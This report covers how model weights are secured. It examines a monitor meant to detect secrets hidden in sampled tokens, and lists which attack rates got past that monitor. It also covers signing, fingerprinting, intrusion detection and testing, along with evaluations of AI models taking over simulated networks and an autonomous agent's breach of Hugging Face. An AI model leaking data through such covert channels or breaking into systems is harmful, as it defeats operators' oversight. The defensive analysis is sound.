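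They ran the stronger attack at three rates for each model. The table gives the share of test streams in which the monitor raised an alarm within 250 answers. The attack's rate, in bits per token, is in brackets.

| Model | Weaker attack: median answers before alarm | Stronger attack, lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% (0.007) | 46% (0.018) | 100% (0.036) |
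| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% (0.010) | 0% (0.024) | 2% (0.046) |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 6% (0.010) | 100% (0.026) | 100% (0.047) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% (0.007) | 0% (0.017) | 0% (0.030) |

The monitor detected the weaker attack in every stream and never raised an alarm on honest traffic. It detected the stronger attack every time in three of the twelve settings, some of the time in another three, and never in the remaining six.

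The rate of the attack doesn't fully explain these differences. The monitor always caught the attack on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token but never caught the one on Qwen3-30B-A3B at 0.030. Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMoE are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. Their honest answers contained three to four times as many mismatches as those of the other two models, including more at positions that weren't close ties, so the attack was easier to hide. A small rounding difference might send a token to a different sub-network and grow from there. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, since four models are too few to separate the effect of the design from the models' other differences.

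The checker by Rinberg and colleagues did badly on the same data. It raised an alarm in 98 to 100 per cent of honest streams and in none from the weaker attack. It also did so in most streams from the stronger attack, but with so many false alarms, this is little evidence of theft. The checker missed the weaker attack because that attacker picks only tokens near the top of the model's ranking, which the checker classifies as suspicious at worst. Honest streams set off alarms because the random noise occasionally leads an honest server to choose a low-ranked token, which the checker classifies as dangerous if the trusted machine produces a different token at that point.

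This comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method, because Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested it with a rule that Rinberg and colleagues never proposed: raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. Under that rule, even a very low error rate per token eventually produces a false alarm. For Llama-3.2-3B, 98.4 per cent of honest streams triggered an alarm, which is what one would expect if only about four of the 250 honest answers contained a dangerous token. If each of those four contained just one, the false-positive rate would be about 0.008 per cent. That is close to the 0.01 per cent in the earlier paper's introduction and far below the 1 per cent in its abstract, although the earlier claim was about a different model.

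### From the test to a real service

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues collected 250 answers per setting and made each of the 1,000 streams by drawing 250 times from that pool, with repeats allowed, so the streams are not separate experiments. They show that the result doesn't depend on the order of the answers, but not how well the monitor would work with new prompts or on another machine. The absence of false alarms is also based on one set of 250 honest answers per model. Still, it is reassuring that the evidence from these answers, in their original order, never rose above about 1.2, when an alarm requires 200.

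The 1 per cent guarantee holds only if the honest event rates the operator measured still apply. The operator has to measure them while the server is known to be clean, with the same model, hardware, software and mix of prompts as in normal service. A software update could raise the number of honest mismatches and trigger a false alarm, so the operator would have to measure again. Customers' prompts also change over time, and an accomplice can choose prompts that produce many near-ties.

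The test server handled one request at a time, whereas a commercial server handles many together, which Rinberg and colleagues describe as the most common source of numerical noise. A real service may therefore produce more mismatches when no theft is occurring than the test did, which would make theft harder to detect.

Some of the missed attacks might be detectable with more data. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set the limits on event rates using only 125 honest answers per model, so the cautious limit for an event that never occurred in them is about 5.6 per cent. With 1,250 answers it would be about 0.6 per cent, and the monitor could react to much rarer events. A commercial service could easily collect that many, and could monitor far more than 250 answers. More data wouldn't help against a thief whose deviations match the honest pattern exactly.

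Both attacks work only if the API gives the accomplice the probabilities of the leading candidate tokens along with the text. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that Anthropic's main interface has no field for these probabilities, that OpenAI doesn't list them as a feature of GPT-5.6, and that Google is phasing them out for Gemini 3.x. Withholding them blocks both attacks, but a thief could switch to a slower method that needs only the text. The rates in the table are theoretical estimates, because nobody measured how much data an accomplice actually recovered.

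The studies of Token-DiFR, the information limit and the new monitor share an author, Keri Warr of Anthropic, so they don't independently confirm one another.

### Weights and small secrets

At a leak rate of 0.03 bits per token, a thief needs about 33 tokens for each bit of the secret. This slow rate therefore protects large secrets better than small ones.

| Secret | Size | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
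| Weights of a one-terabyte model | 8 trillion bits | About 267 trillion |
| Encryption key | 256 bits | About 8,500 |

This is a serious obstacle to stealing the weights. A company that produces a terabyte of text a day generates roughly 250 billion tokens, at about four bytes each. A thief who controlled every server and used every answer would need nearly three years to send out the weights. Compressing them fourteenfold first, if that worked on such a large model, would reduce this to about eleven weeks, which still gives the operator time to find the intruder by other means.

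Sending the key takes only about 31 answers of the average length in the Qwen3-30B-A3B test. The stronger attack on that model ran at 0.03 bits per token for 250 answers without triggering an alarm, which is long enough in theory to send eight such keys. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that limiting attackers to such low rates might slow the theft of weights enough but doesn't protect small secrets.

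A small secret can also be as useful to a thief as the weights. Rinberg and colleagues describe a thief who copies an encrypted backup of a model from a backup service and then needs only the key to open it. If that key were on a compromised inference server, limiting the server to leaking a few hundredths of a bit per token would hardly delay the theft. Replacing the key regularly wouldn't help much either, because a busy server can send the 31 answers needed within seconds. The operator has to keep such keys off the server, or in hardware that lets the server use a key without being able to read it.

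## How do the three defences work together in a deployment?

Signing, fingerprinting and intrusion detection work at different stages of an attack, so one may catch an intruder that another missed. In a made-up example, a company trains a 140-gigabyte model, converts it on a build machine and serves it to customers. An intruder steals an engineer's password, enters the build network, replaces a model file and copies the weights. Months later, the intruder sells access to a modified copy through an API.

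### One attack, from break-in to resale

Only intrusion detection can help during the break-in. The intruder logs in from an address the engineer has never used, and the access log records the account, the address and the time. If this raises an alert, an analyst can phone the engineer and lock the account. But the alert may arrive among hundreds of false ones, and an intruder who works through the engineer's own laptop during office hours may not trigger an alert.

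The intruder then replaces one of the weight files. If the company signed the weights when training ended, the build machine's signature check fails before the conversion starts. The error message can give the file's name, its hash in the manifest and its hash on disk. The engineer in charge of the release stops it and calls the security team. If the intruder replaces the file before the company signs it, the only trace may be a host agent's record that an unfamiliar program wrote to the file.

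The signature doesn't help when the intruder copies the weights. The host agent can report that a strange program is reading them, and a network sensor can report a large transfer. Their logs record which account read the files, how much data left and where it went. The security team can cut the connection, but at one gigabit per second the transfer takes only about 19 minutes. The sensors may miss a thief who copies the weights through the conversion program, which normally reads them, or who copies them during a real release.

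This intruder made a mistake by replacing the file first. A careful thief would copy the weights before changing anything, because a failed signature check is a much clearer warning than an odd login, and the team may then isolate the build machine before the weights are stolen.

When a thief starts selling access to a stolen copy of the model, the company's sensors can't detect it, because it runs on a network they don't monitor. The company can still send its fingerprint's secret questions to the thief's API. If the answers match, its lawyers have a reason to ask a court for access to the weights. The test may fail if the thief filters out the questions, and the company can't run it if the thief keeps the model private.

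Fingerprints usually come into use this late because they need a suspect model, and searching a whole model hub for stolen copies would raise too many false alarms. Signing can't replace fingerprinting here because the thief is passing off the company's model as their own. CoSAI lists intellectual property protection among the benefits of signing, but its reason is that nobody can pass off a model as the work of a developer who signs everything.

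A fingerprint match doesn't identify the thief, but the file-access logs from the earlier steps can show which account and machine accessed the model, and when. If the company deletes those logs after 90 days and the thief waits four months before using the model, investigators will have much less evidence.

### Where to check the signature

A signature check can only reveal changes made before the check. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, and at the latest when the developer stores the model in a hub. It also recommends that hubs check signatures between upload and download, and reject models with invalid signatures or with files missing from the manifest. The table shows what an attacker can still do after each check.

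| Point of the check | Changes it can reveal | What an attacker can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | A file altered after training | The files during upload |
| In the registry or hub | A file altered during upload; extra files | The hub's stored copy, or the files on their way to the user |
| After download | A file altered at the hub or on the way | The copy on the server's disk |
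| Immediately before loading | A file altered on disk | The weights in memory |

Suppose the company's build machine verifies the original weights at noon and finishes converting them at one o'clock. If the intruder replaces the converted file at two, the noon check can't detect the change. The company has to sign the converted file when the conversion ends, and the inference server has to check that signature before loading the file.

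Even if every user checks signatures, a malicious distributor can still supply an old version of a model with a genuine signature. CoSAI's claim that signing "completely" eliminates the risk of such a distributor altering a model is therefore too strong. CoSAI also points out that users can save time by checking only the files they need, for example when a hub offers the same weights in several formats. Those files include the configuration and chat template, which the user has to remember to check.

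### A gap on the download path

Many companies run their inference servers on Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across a group of machines. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (July 2026) studied how models reach those servers. The study used KServe, an open-source platform for serving models on Kubernetes.

Kubernetes can check a program before it starts, at a stage called admission. Programs come in packages called container images, and a request to run one can include the hash of its contents. A checking tool can verify the publisher's signature on that hash and refuse the request if the signature is invalid.

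The model is usually separate from the package. After admission, a helper program called the storage initializer downloads the model from a storage service or a hub. The admission check receives the model's address but not its contents, so an attacker who controls the storage can supply a different file. Looking up the file's hash during admission doesn't solve this, because the attacker can swap the file between the lookup and the download.

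Kliukovkin found this gap by analysing how KServe works and did not stage an attack. The gap affects two of the four delivery methods he examined, including the common method of downloading loose files. An operator can avoid it by putting the model in a container image, though current checking tools may need extra configuration to find the reference to that image. For loose files, he proposes checking the hash and signature in the storage initializer, which handles every downloaded byte.

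He measured delivery times on one cloud machine with 32 gigabytes of memory, using files of 2, 14 and 140 gigabytes. The largest was the size of a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per weight. Most of each file was random data, which is reasonable for timing a download. The storage service ran on the same machine, so internet speeds didn't affect the results.

Packaging also affected how quickly a server could start. The first start with the 140-gigabyte package took about 76 minutes, compared with 39 minutes for loose files, because the machine had to write the package to disk and then unpack it. Later starts on the same machine took 11.7 seconds with the package, compared with about 41 minutes for loose files, which the initializer downloaded again. An operator who often adds servers therefore has a reason to use packages even without the security benefit.

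In a separate test, Kliukovkin measured the cost of computing a SHA-256 hash of the loose files.

| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hash during download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hash after download | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing during the download added almost no time, because the processor could hash each piece while waiting for the next. Hashing the 140-gigabyte file afterwards added about 20 minutes, or 53 per cent. The file was too large to stay in memory, so the machine had to read it from disk again.

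Kliukovkin calls hashing during the download "free at any scale that matters", but his download ran at about 63 megabytes per second. A server with a 25-gigabit connection and fast disks could receive about 3 gigabytes per second. That is faster than the hashing speed implied by Spoczynski and Melara's estimate, so hashing might slow the download unless the server hashed several files at once. The recommendation to hash during the download is still sound, because it avoids reading the file twice.

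Kliukovkin did not measure the signature check itself. It shouldn't take longer for larger models, but a Sigstore check may involve contacting outside services. His measurements support his own proposal, but he has published the test code and data so that others can repeat the tests.

Even after this check, other programs in the same pod (a group of containers that Kubernetes runs together) may be able to change the verified files in the short time before the inference program loads them. If only the inference program restarts, it loads the files again without a new check. Kliukovkin's design makes the folder holding the files read-only for the inference program, but relies on the operator to keep malicious programs out of the pod.

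### Turning a failed check into an alert

Kliukovkin's proposal has two modes. In "enforce" mode, the server doesn't start if the check fails for any reason, including a missing signature or a crash in the checking program. The check has to be this strict because an attacker who controls the storage could otherwise bypass it by deleting the signature. The attacker can still stop new servers from starting, which Kliukovkin accepts so that a server never loads an unverified model.

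In "warn" mode, the server starts anyway and KServe records the failure as an event. Kliukovkin intends this mode for companies that are still signing their older models, and says it shouldn't count as a security control. The event can still help the security team if the company forwards it to its IDS. In the attack above, a warning might lead the team to the intruder, but customers would receive answers from the altered model until somebody acted on the warning.

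Enforce mode needs an alert too. Otherwise, the engineers on duty may see only a server that won't start, and fix the problem by turning off the check. The alert should include the file's name, the expected and actual hashes, the signer's identity, and the machine that reported the failure.

These details help the team tell an accident from an attack. If one server's copy fails the check and a second download passes, the first was probably damaged during download. If every server reports the same wrong hash, somebody has changed the file at the source. An engineer may have forgotten to sign a new release, so the team should check the release schedule before treating the alert as a break-in.

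If a failed check blocks a new model, servers already running can continue with the previous one. The block is more disruptive if the company shuts down all its servers when demand is low, because it then has to start new ones for the next customer.

### Who signs models, and who checks?

NVIDIA has signed all its own models published in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025, according to its account in CoSAI's September 2025 paper. The account describes NGC as the first major hub to provide signatures on this scale. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the OMS format, lists NGC and Google's Kaggle as hubs adopting it. OpenSSF (2025) also thanks contributors from Google, Intel, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and Red Hat, but contributing to the format doesn't commit a company to signing its models.

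Neither CoSAI nor HiddenLayer reports how many published models are signed. Prominent models can lack a signature, as gpt-oss-20b did in October 2025.

Even a reliable count would reveal little about how many users check signatures. Kliukovkin describes signing by publishers as established, but says operators still have to set up checks on downloaded models by hand. Sigstore's model validation operator, which Red Hat includes in a commercial product, adds a signature check only to the pods that a deployment's operators label for it. It checks files that are already in place and doesn't control the download.

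### When one account controls everything

CoSAI argues that attackers who want to hide their involvement have to compromise several parties, such as the system that builds the model and the system behind the signing certificates. This is true only if different people control those systems. In a small company, one administrator account may control the signing key, the verifier's settings and the logs. An intruder who takes over that account can sign a replacement model file, switch the verifier to warn mode and erase the record of both actions.

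Suppose the signature check, the IDS and the review of the logs each miss an attack 10 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

Now suppose the intruder also has a 2 per cent chance of taking over an administrator account that can disable all three:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 2.1%

The shared account makes complete failure about 21 times as likely. Better detectors hardly help, because the chance of complete failure stays at about 2 per cent even if each detector misses only 1 per cent of attacks. Splitting the administrator's powers would help more.

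The company could let only the build system request signatures, and require a second person to approve any change to the verifier. It could also send its logs to a machine where the administrator can add entries but can't delete them. If the company uses Sigstore, somebody other than the administrator should watch the public log for rogue signatures.

Kubernetes can create the same problem. Kliukovkin's design assumes that the company can trust the cluster's control system and the settings for each model, since anyone who can rewrite those settings can remove the check. He proposes letting only people with cluster-wide permissions relax the rules for an individual team. This stops a careless team from switching off its own protection, but makes the cluster-wide accounts more valuable to an attacker.

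Fingerprints can fail along with the other defences. If the company keeps its secret questions on the build network, the intruder can take them with the weights and train the stolen copy to answer differently. The company should store the questions off that network, along with a verified copy of the original weights, which it will need to compare with the suspect model.

### What current guidance asks for

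RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) is the guidance that best fits the theft in the example. It sets out 262 controls to protect weights from organised criminals and insiders, covering 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the controls for companies to introduce gradually over six to twelve months.

The report develops the third level of RAND's earlier scale. RAND (2024) urged companies to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access, and harden the interfaces through which weights could leak. These measures would have helped in the example, where one engineer's password was enough to reach the weights. RAND said that companies could adopt its priority measures within a year, but that none was then in wide use.

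In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below RAND's SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The claim came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it. If the claim is right, both companies remain exposed to the state-backed groups that RAND assigns to the higher levels.

CoSAI's signing paper, which describes three levels of maturity, is more useful for the replaced file. At the first level, a developer signs each model as a set of files, which is enough to detect the replaced weight file. At the second, the signature on a converted or fine-tuned model also links it to the model it came from, so an investigator can trace a converted file back to its source. The third adds signed statements about how the developer made and tested the model, which an operator's software can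 check automatically against company rules.

CoSAI expects companies at different levels to exchange models and recommends fallbacks for suppliers who offer only basic signatures. An operator should decide in advance which suppliers may use a fallback. Otherwise, an attacker could remove the detailed record and present the model with only its basic signature.

In an October 2026 paper for companies that run open-weight models themselves, Microsoft and NVIDIA argue that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves", Help Net Security reports. A company that tests a model thoroughly but never verifies its origin might therefore be testing an altered copy. Microsoft and NVIDIA also recommend watching for new variants of a model and for changes to the repositories that distribute it. A model's owner could use a fingerprint to tell whether a new variant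 came from its model.

Their paper also recommends input filters, output moderation, access restrictions and rate limits, because a company can update these faster than it can retrain a model. It is the first in a planned series, and later papers will cover the systems built around a model.

NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, includes many of the same measures, though it is not specific to AI. Control CM-14 requires an organisation to prevent the installation of software and firmware it selects unless they have an approved digital signature. SI-7 requires tools that detect unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information, and SI-4 covers monitoring for attacks. A weight file clearly counts as information, so SI-7 applies to it, but CM-14 covers it only if the operator includes models in the list of software that needs a signature.

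NIST groups these controls into baselines for systems of low, moderate and high importance. The moderate baseline includes SI-4 and SI-7 and requires organisations to make detected changes part of incident response, but it does not include CM-14. NIST (2026) proposes AI-specific guidance that assumes organisations already meet the moderate baseline. An organisation could meet that baseline without requiring a signature on any model, so the AI guidance would have to add the requirement.

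That guidance is taking longer than planned. NIST aimed to publish the first draft of its "overlays", which adapt the general controls to AI, early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In late August 2026, the latest step listed on its project page was an annotated outline from January, covering the use and fine-tuning of predictive AI. NIST has also released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its broader cybersecurity framework to AI.

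A separate draft, SP 800-239, covers the data centres where companies train and run models. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* explains that the draft divides responsibility between the data centre's operator, its tenants and the models' owners, but concentrates on the operator. If the company in the example rents its servers, it would need to agree with the operator on who monitors the network and who keeps the logs. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 25 September 2026. The guidance is voluntary for private companies, although Mondaq expects parts of the final version to appear in government contracts.

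In November 2026, NIST published the findings of a May workshop on AI incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency plans to update its guidance on incident response and may extend its logging guidance to cover events in a model's life cycle, provenance and forensic evidence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants warned that ordinary network and machine monitoring may miss changes in a model's behaviour. They also noted that investigators may struggle to reproduce an incident, because a model can give different answers to similar inputs. If a log recorded the loaded model's hash with each answer, investigators would at least know which model to test.

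## How are these defences tested against current threats?

Each of the three defences can stop working without anyone noticing. If an engineer switches signature checks to warn mode during an emergency and forgets to switch them back, the servers still start as usual. A disconnected sensor raises no alerts, which looks the same as a day without attacks. To find such failures, the operator has to run controlled attacks on its own system. The tester should write down the attack, the correct outcome and how the result will be measured beforehand, so that someone else can repeat the test after the system changes.

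### Testing signature checks

The tester starts with a correctly signed model and prepares a faulty version for each way the check could fail.

| Case | What the tester does | What the server should do |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine model | Changes nothing | Load it |
| Changed file | Changes one byte of a weight file or the chat template | Refuse it and name the file |
| Omitted file | Deletes a file listed in the manifest | Refuse it |
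| Extra file | Adds a script that the manifest doesn't list | Refuse it |
| Missing signature | Deletes the signature file | Refuse it |
| Wrong signer | Signs the model with somebody else's valid key | Refuse it |
| Revoked key | Signs the model with a test key, then revokes the key's certificate | Refuse it once the revocation takes effect |
| Old version | Offers an earlier release with its genuine signature | Refuse it if the operator requires the current release |

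The server should refuse every faulty version and load every genuine one. The tester has to deliver the files by the route that production servers use, because running `model_signing verify` by hand doesn't show whether a server runs the check. Each refusal should also alert the security team.

The old version is the most likely to go undetected, since an ordinary signature check accepts it. The tester should also measure how long servers keep accepting the revoked key.

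A signature check gives the same result whenever it gets the same files and settings, so repeating a case 30 times on one server adds almost nothing. Running each case once on every type of server and every download route is more useful.

### Comparing a model before and after compilation

A signature check can't show whether a compiled model behaves like the original. A tester can check this by running both on the same inputs and counting how often their answers agree. For language models, a better test is to give both versions the same text and compare the scores they give each token, as in inference verification.

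Compilation causes small differences even when nobody has tampered with it. The tester can measure these by compiling a trusted model with the same settings, then look for larger differences in the model under test. As with scanning for backdoors, the comparison has to use the exact engine that will go into service.

Close agreement on ordinary inputs doesn't rule out a backdoor. If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, a test with 10,000 ordinary prompts has only about a 1 per cent chance of including it. An attacker can also choose a trigger that never occurs in ordinary prompts.

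### The Weight Custody Manifest's 91 checks

A test suite can also pass without using the hardware that the defence relies on. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in hardware-isolated environments. A developer can use the standard to keep a model's weights encrypted until a customer's server proves it meets the developer's conditions.

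The server first requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. Its processor then produces an attestation that ties the challenge to the running program, as does its GPU if the developer requires it. The broker checks that the certificates and signatures are valid and have not been revoked, and that the attestation is fresh. It then encrypts the decryption key so that only that program can read it. If any check fails, the server gets no key.

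The public test suite has 91 checks: 32 at the first level, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth. They use synthetic root certificates and skip verifying the GPU cryptographically. Passing therefore shows that the software follows the standard's rules when given made-up evidence, but not that any real chip is genuine or protects its secrets.

Synthetic certificates make sense for testing the software, since a tester can't easily ask a chip maker to revoke a real one. But a developer also needs to run the exchange on the machines it plans to use. OPAQUE says it has done this on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. Even a successful hardware test can't rule out forged signatures, because an attacker who has extracted a signing key from a chip can produce signatures that look just like the chip's own.

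### What 30 successful trials prove

Fingerprints and intrusion detection give less predictable results than signature checks, so the number of trials matters more. Suppose a tester simulates 30 thefts and the IDS detects all of them. If the system's true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is

P(no misses) = (1 − p)³⁰

At 95 per cent confidence, the tester can rule out any miss rate that would make the result less than 5 per cent likely:

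(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

A system that misses almost one theft in ten could therefore still get a perfect score. The table gives this limit for other numbers of trials.

| Independent trials with no misses | Highest miss rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Independent trials are hard to run. If the tester runs the same script 30 times and the IDS has a rule that recognises the script, the 30 detections are closer to one independent result than to 30. The tester should vary the account, machine, time of day, destination and transfer speed. But the limit still applies only to the kinds of theft tested, and a real thief may look for one that wasn't.

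### Testing fingerprints

A fingerprint test needs modified copies of the original model, unrelated models, and a host that tries to evade detection. The tester uses the modified copies to measure how many thefts the fingerprint would detect after fine-tuning, quantization, pruning and merging, and the unrelated models to measure the false-positive rate. The tester should set the match threshold on one group of unrelated models and measure the false-positive rate on another.

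In a fingerprinting test, a hostile host should try to evade the fingerprint, as in Nasery and colleagues' attacks on ten schemes. The tester should report how often the host escapes detection and how much the evasion degrades its service.

Independent models are harder to find than modified copies, because so many public models descend from the same few base models. The calculation for missed thefts also applies to false matches. Wu and colleagues used at most 11 independent models for any one original. Even with no false matches, that is too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 24 per cent. To rule out a rate of 1 per cent, a tester would need 299 independent models and no false matches.

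A fingerprint can also score well because the test is easy. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) compared existing fingerprints for image classifiers with a very simple method. The owner finds images that the original model labels wrongly and checks whether the suspect model makes the same mistakes. The method uses mistakes because they are more distinctive than correct answers.

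An exact copy always makes the same mistakes. For an unrelated model, the chance that one such image tells it apart from the original is at least

(δ − (1 − α′)) / (1 − α)

Here α is the original's accuracy, α′ is the suspect's accuracy, and δ is the share of all images on which they disagree. Suppose the original is 90 per cent accurate, the suspect is 95 per cent accurate, and they disagree on 12 per cent of images. The suspect is wrong on only 5 per cent of images, so at least 7 of the 12 percentage points must come from images that the original gets wrong. The original gets 10 per cent of images wrong, so the models disagree on at least 70 per cent of those. If the owner tests 21 of these images, chosen independently, and goes by the majority, the chance of a false match is at most about 2.6 per cent.

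This guarantee doesn't cover modified copies, so Godinot and colleagues tested how well fingerprints detect them on two existing benchmarks, ModelReuse and SACBench. The table shows the share of copies that some of the methods found with 100 questions, with the threshold set for a false-positive rate of at most 5 per cent. SAC, ModelDiff and IPGuard are earlier fingerprints.

| How the thief made the copy | Simple method | SAC | ModelDiff | IPGuard | Random images |
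|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied it exactly | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quantized it | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Fine-tuned it | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruned it | 91% | 92% | 94% | 94% | 71% |
| Trained a new model on the original's probabilities | 78% | 81% | 59% | 64% | 46% |
| Trained a new model on the original's labels | 46% | 59% | 14% | 12% | 7% |

All the methods, including a simple one that compared the models' answers on random images, found every exact copy and every fine-tuned copy. Their results differed only when the thief had trained a new model on the original's answers. A high average score on these benchmarks may only mean that most of the cases were easy.

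Godinot and colleagues say that their simple method equals or beats every earlier scheme. That claim is slightly too strong, since SAC found 59 per cent of the copies trained on labels and the simple method found 46. But the simple method found clearly more of these copies than ModelDiff and IPGuard, which are much more complicated.

The benchmarks explain part of the result. SAC relies on models' mistakes to detect stolen copies, and in SACBench, which SAC's developers created, those mistakes make the copies easy to tell from unrelated models. The models in SACBench also vary less than those in ModelReuse, which may make fingerprints tested on SACBench look better than they are.

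Most fingerprints improved little after 50 to 100 questions, and ModelDiff and SAC got worse between 100 and 400. Another scheme, Zest, needs 1,000 to 128,000 questions, which a suspicious host would probably notice.

Godinot and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they describe hosts who try to evade detection as an open problem. Their main lesson is that anyone who proposes a complicated fingerprint should show that it beats a simple one on the same copies, and this should apply to language models too.

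### Replayed traffic, simulated thefts and canaries

Replaying recorded traffic is a good way to measure an IDS's false alarms. The operator records normal traffic for a few weeks, including a model release and a large backup, and plays it back to a sensor on an isolated network. If the recording contains no attacks, every alert is false. The operator can repeat the test with the same recording whenever a rule changes.

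The operator can then add recorded attacks to see how many the sensor detects. Such tests usually contain a far higher proportion of attacks than real traffic does, so the share of alerts that are true can be misleading. In a test where half the events are malicious, 99.9 per cent of the alerts from the detector in the earlier base-rate example would be true, compared with about 1 per cent in the company's daily traffic. The operator should therefore report false alarms per day.

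Replayed traffic doesn't change when an IPS blocks a connection, and it doesn't test the host agents. To test these, the operator needs to simulate a theft on the real system. A tester can fill a file with random bytes until it is as large as the weights, put it in the model store, and send it to an outside machine that the company controls. The tester should try this at full speed, in small pieces over several days, and through an account that normally reads models. Random bytes are safe to lose, but they might not trigger a rule that looks for a particular weight format, so a worthless model in that format is better for some tests.

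Control SC-7(10) in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) includes exfiltration tests of this kind. NIST's test for anti-malware tools, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SI-3(6) Testing And Verification*, is a good model for the procedure. The tester introduces code known to be harmless, then verifies that the tool detects it and that somebody reports the incident.

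A canary makes the whole chain easy to test. A tester opens the decoy model without warning the analysts, and records when the alert appears, when an analyst reads it and when somebody locks the account. These times determine how much a real thief could take:

data lost = outbound rate × (time to alert + time to decide + time to cut the connection)

At an outbound rate of one gigabit per second, with delays of 2, 10 and 3 minutes, a thief gets about 112 gigabytes, or 80 per cent of the 140-gigabyte model in the earlier example. The IDS would have detected the theft too late to save most of the weights, but this would still count as a success in a test that records only whether an alert appeared.

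### Penetration tests, red teams and attack simulation

In a penetration test, specialists try to break into an agreed set of systems and report the weaknesses they find. The security team often knows about the test beforehand, so the results reveal more about the systems than about the team's ability to notice an attack.

Red-team exercises are usually more realistic. The testers imitate a specific kind of attacker with a specific goal, such as obtaining the model's weights, and only a few managers know about the exercise. RAND recommends that AI companies hire outside red teams to simulate the attackers they are likely to face.

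Red teams are expensive, so a company may run only one exercise a year, which is a very small sample. Attack simulation is easier to repeat. Software carries out a fixed list of harmless attack steps, such as opening the decoy model or starting a command shell, and records which of them raised an alert. It can run every night, but it won't find a new route into the network as a good red team might.

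Testers can choose the steps from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that the US research organisation MITRE maintains. One entry, "Data Transfer Size Limits", describes sending stolen data in small pieces to stay below the threshold for an alert. A tester could imitate this by sending out a 12-gigabyte decoy in 50-megabyte pieces. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-4* maps NIST's system-monitoring control to ATT&CK techniques, which helps operators pick techniques that their monitoring should address.

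ATLAS is MITRE's equivalent of ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems, such as poisoning a model's training data. An operator that used only ATT&CK might test its network thoroughly but not its model files. MITRE's SAFE-AI framework combines ATLAS with NIST standards to help organisations select and assess security controls.

Neither catalogue gives the probability of stopping an attack. An operator may detect one example each of 90 per cent of the listed techniques but still miss other versions of them, and a thief needs only one method that works.

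### AI models as attackers

Companies now also need to prepare for attacks by AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models attack simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to take over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps in April 2026, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

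In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done so in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", a 7-step attack on an industrial control system that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts, Mythos Preview's rise from 3 to 6 on the range could be partly luck, but its success on Cooling Tower also suggests the model had improved.

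The ranges in these tests had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alert. AISI said in July that this was still the case. The results show that an AI model can take over a weakly defended network once it has access, but not how it would perform against a working IDS. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that, according to AISI, the evidence doesn't show how models perform against defended company systems. AISI plans to build ranges with monitoring and real-time incident response.

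Alerts could make a large difference to such a long attack. If each of the 32 steps independently had a 5 per cent chance of raising an alert, a complete attack would have only about a 19 per cent chance of raising none. However, a model might choose steps that are less likely to raise alerts, and the defenders would still have to react in time.

Test results also depend on how much computing power the attacker uses. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the two ranges. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used during an attack added roughly the same amount of progress, and the gains had not levelled off at the largest amounts tested. A defender who tests with little computing power may therefore underestimate an attacker who uses more.

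Defenders could also use these models as a cheaper form of red team. A company could run one against an isolated copy of its network with the IDS switched on, and record how many steps the model completes before the first alert and before somebody responds. The company could repeat the test dozens of times, which would be impractical with human testers.

Outside simulations, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure in July 2026, although Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models as of 16 July.

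### When to test again

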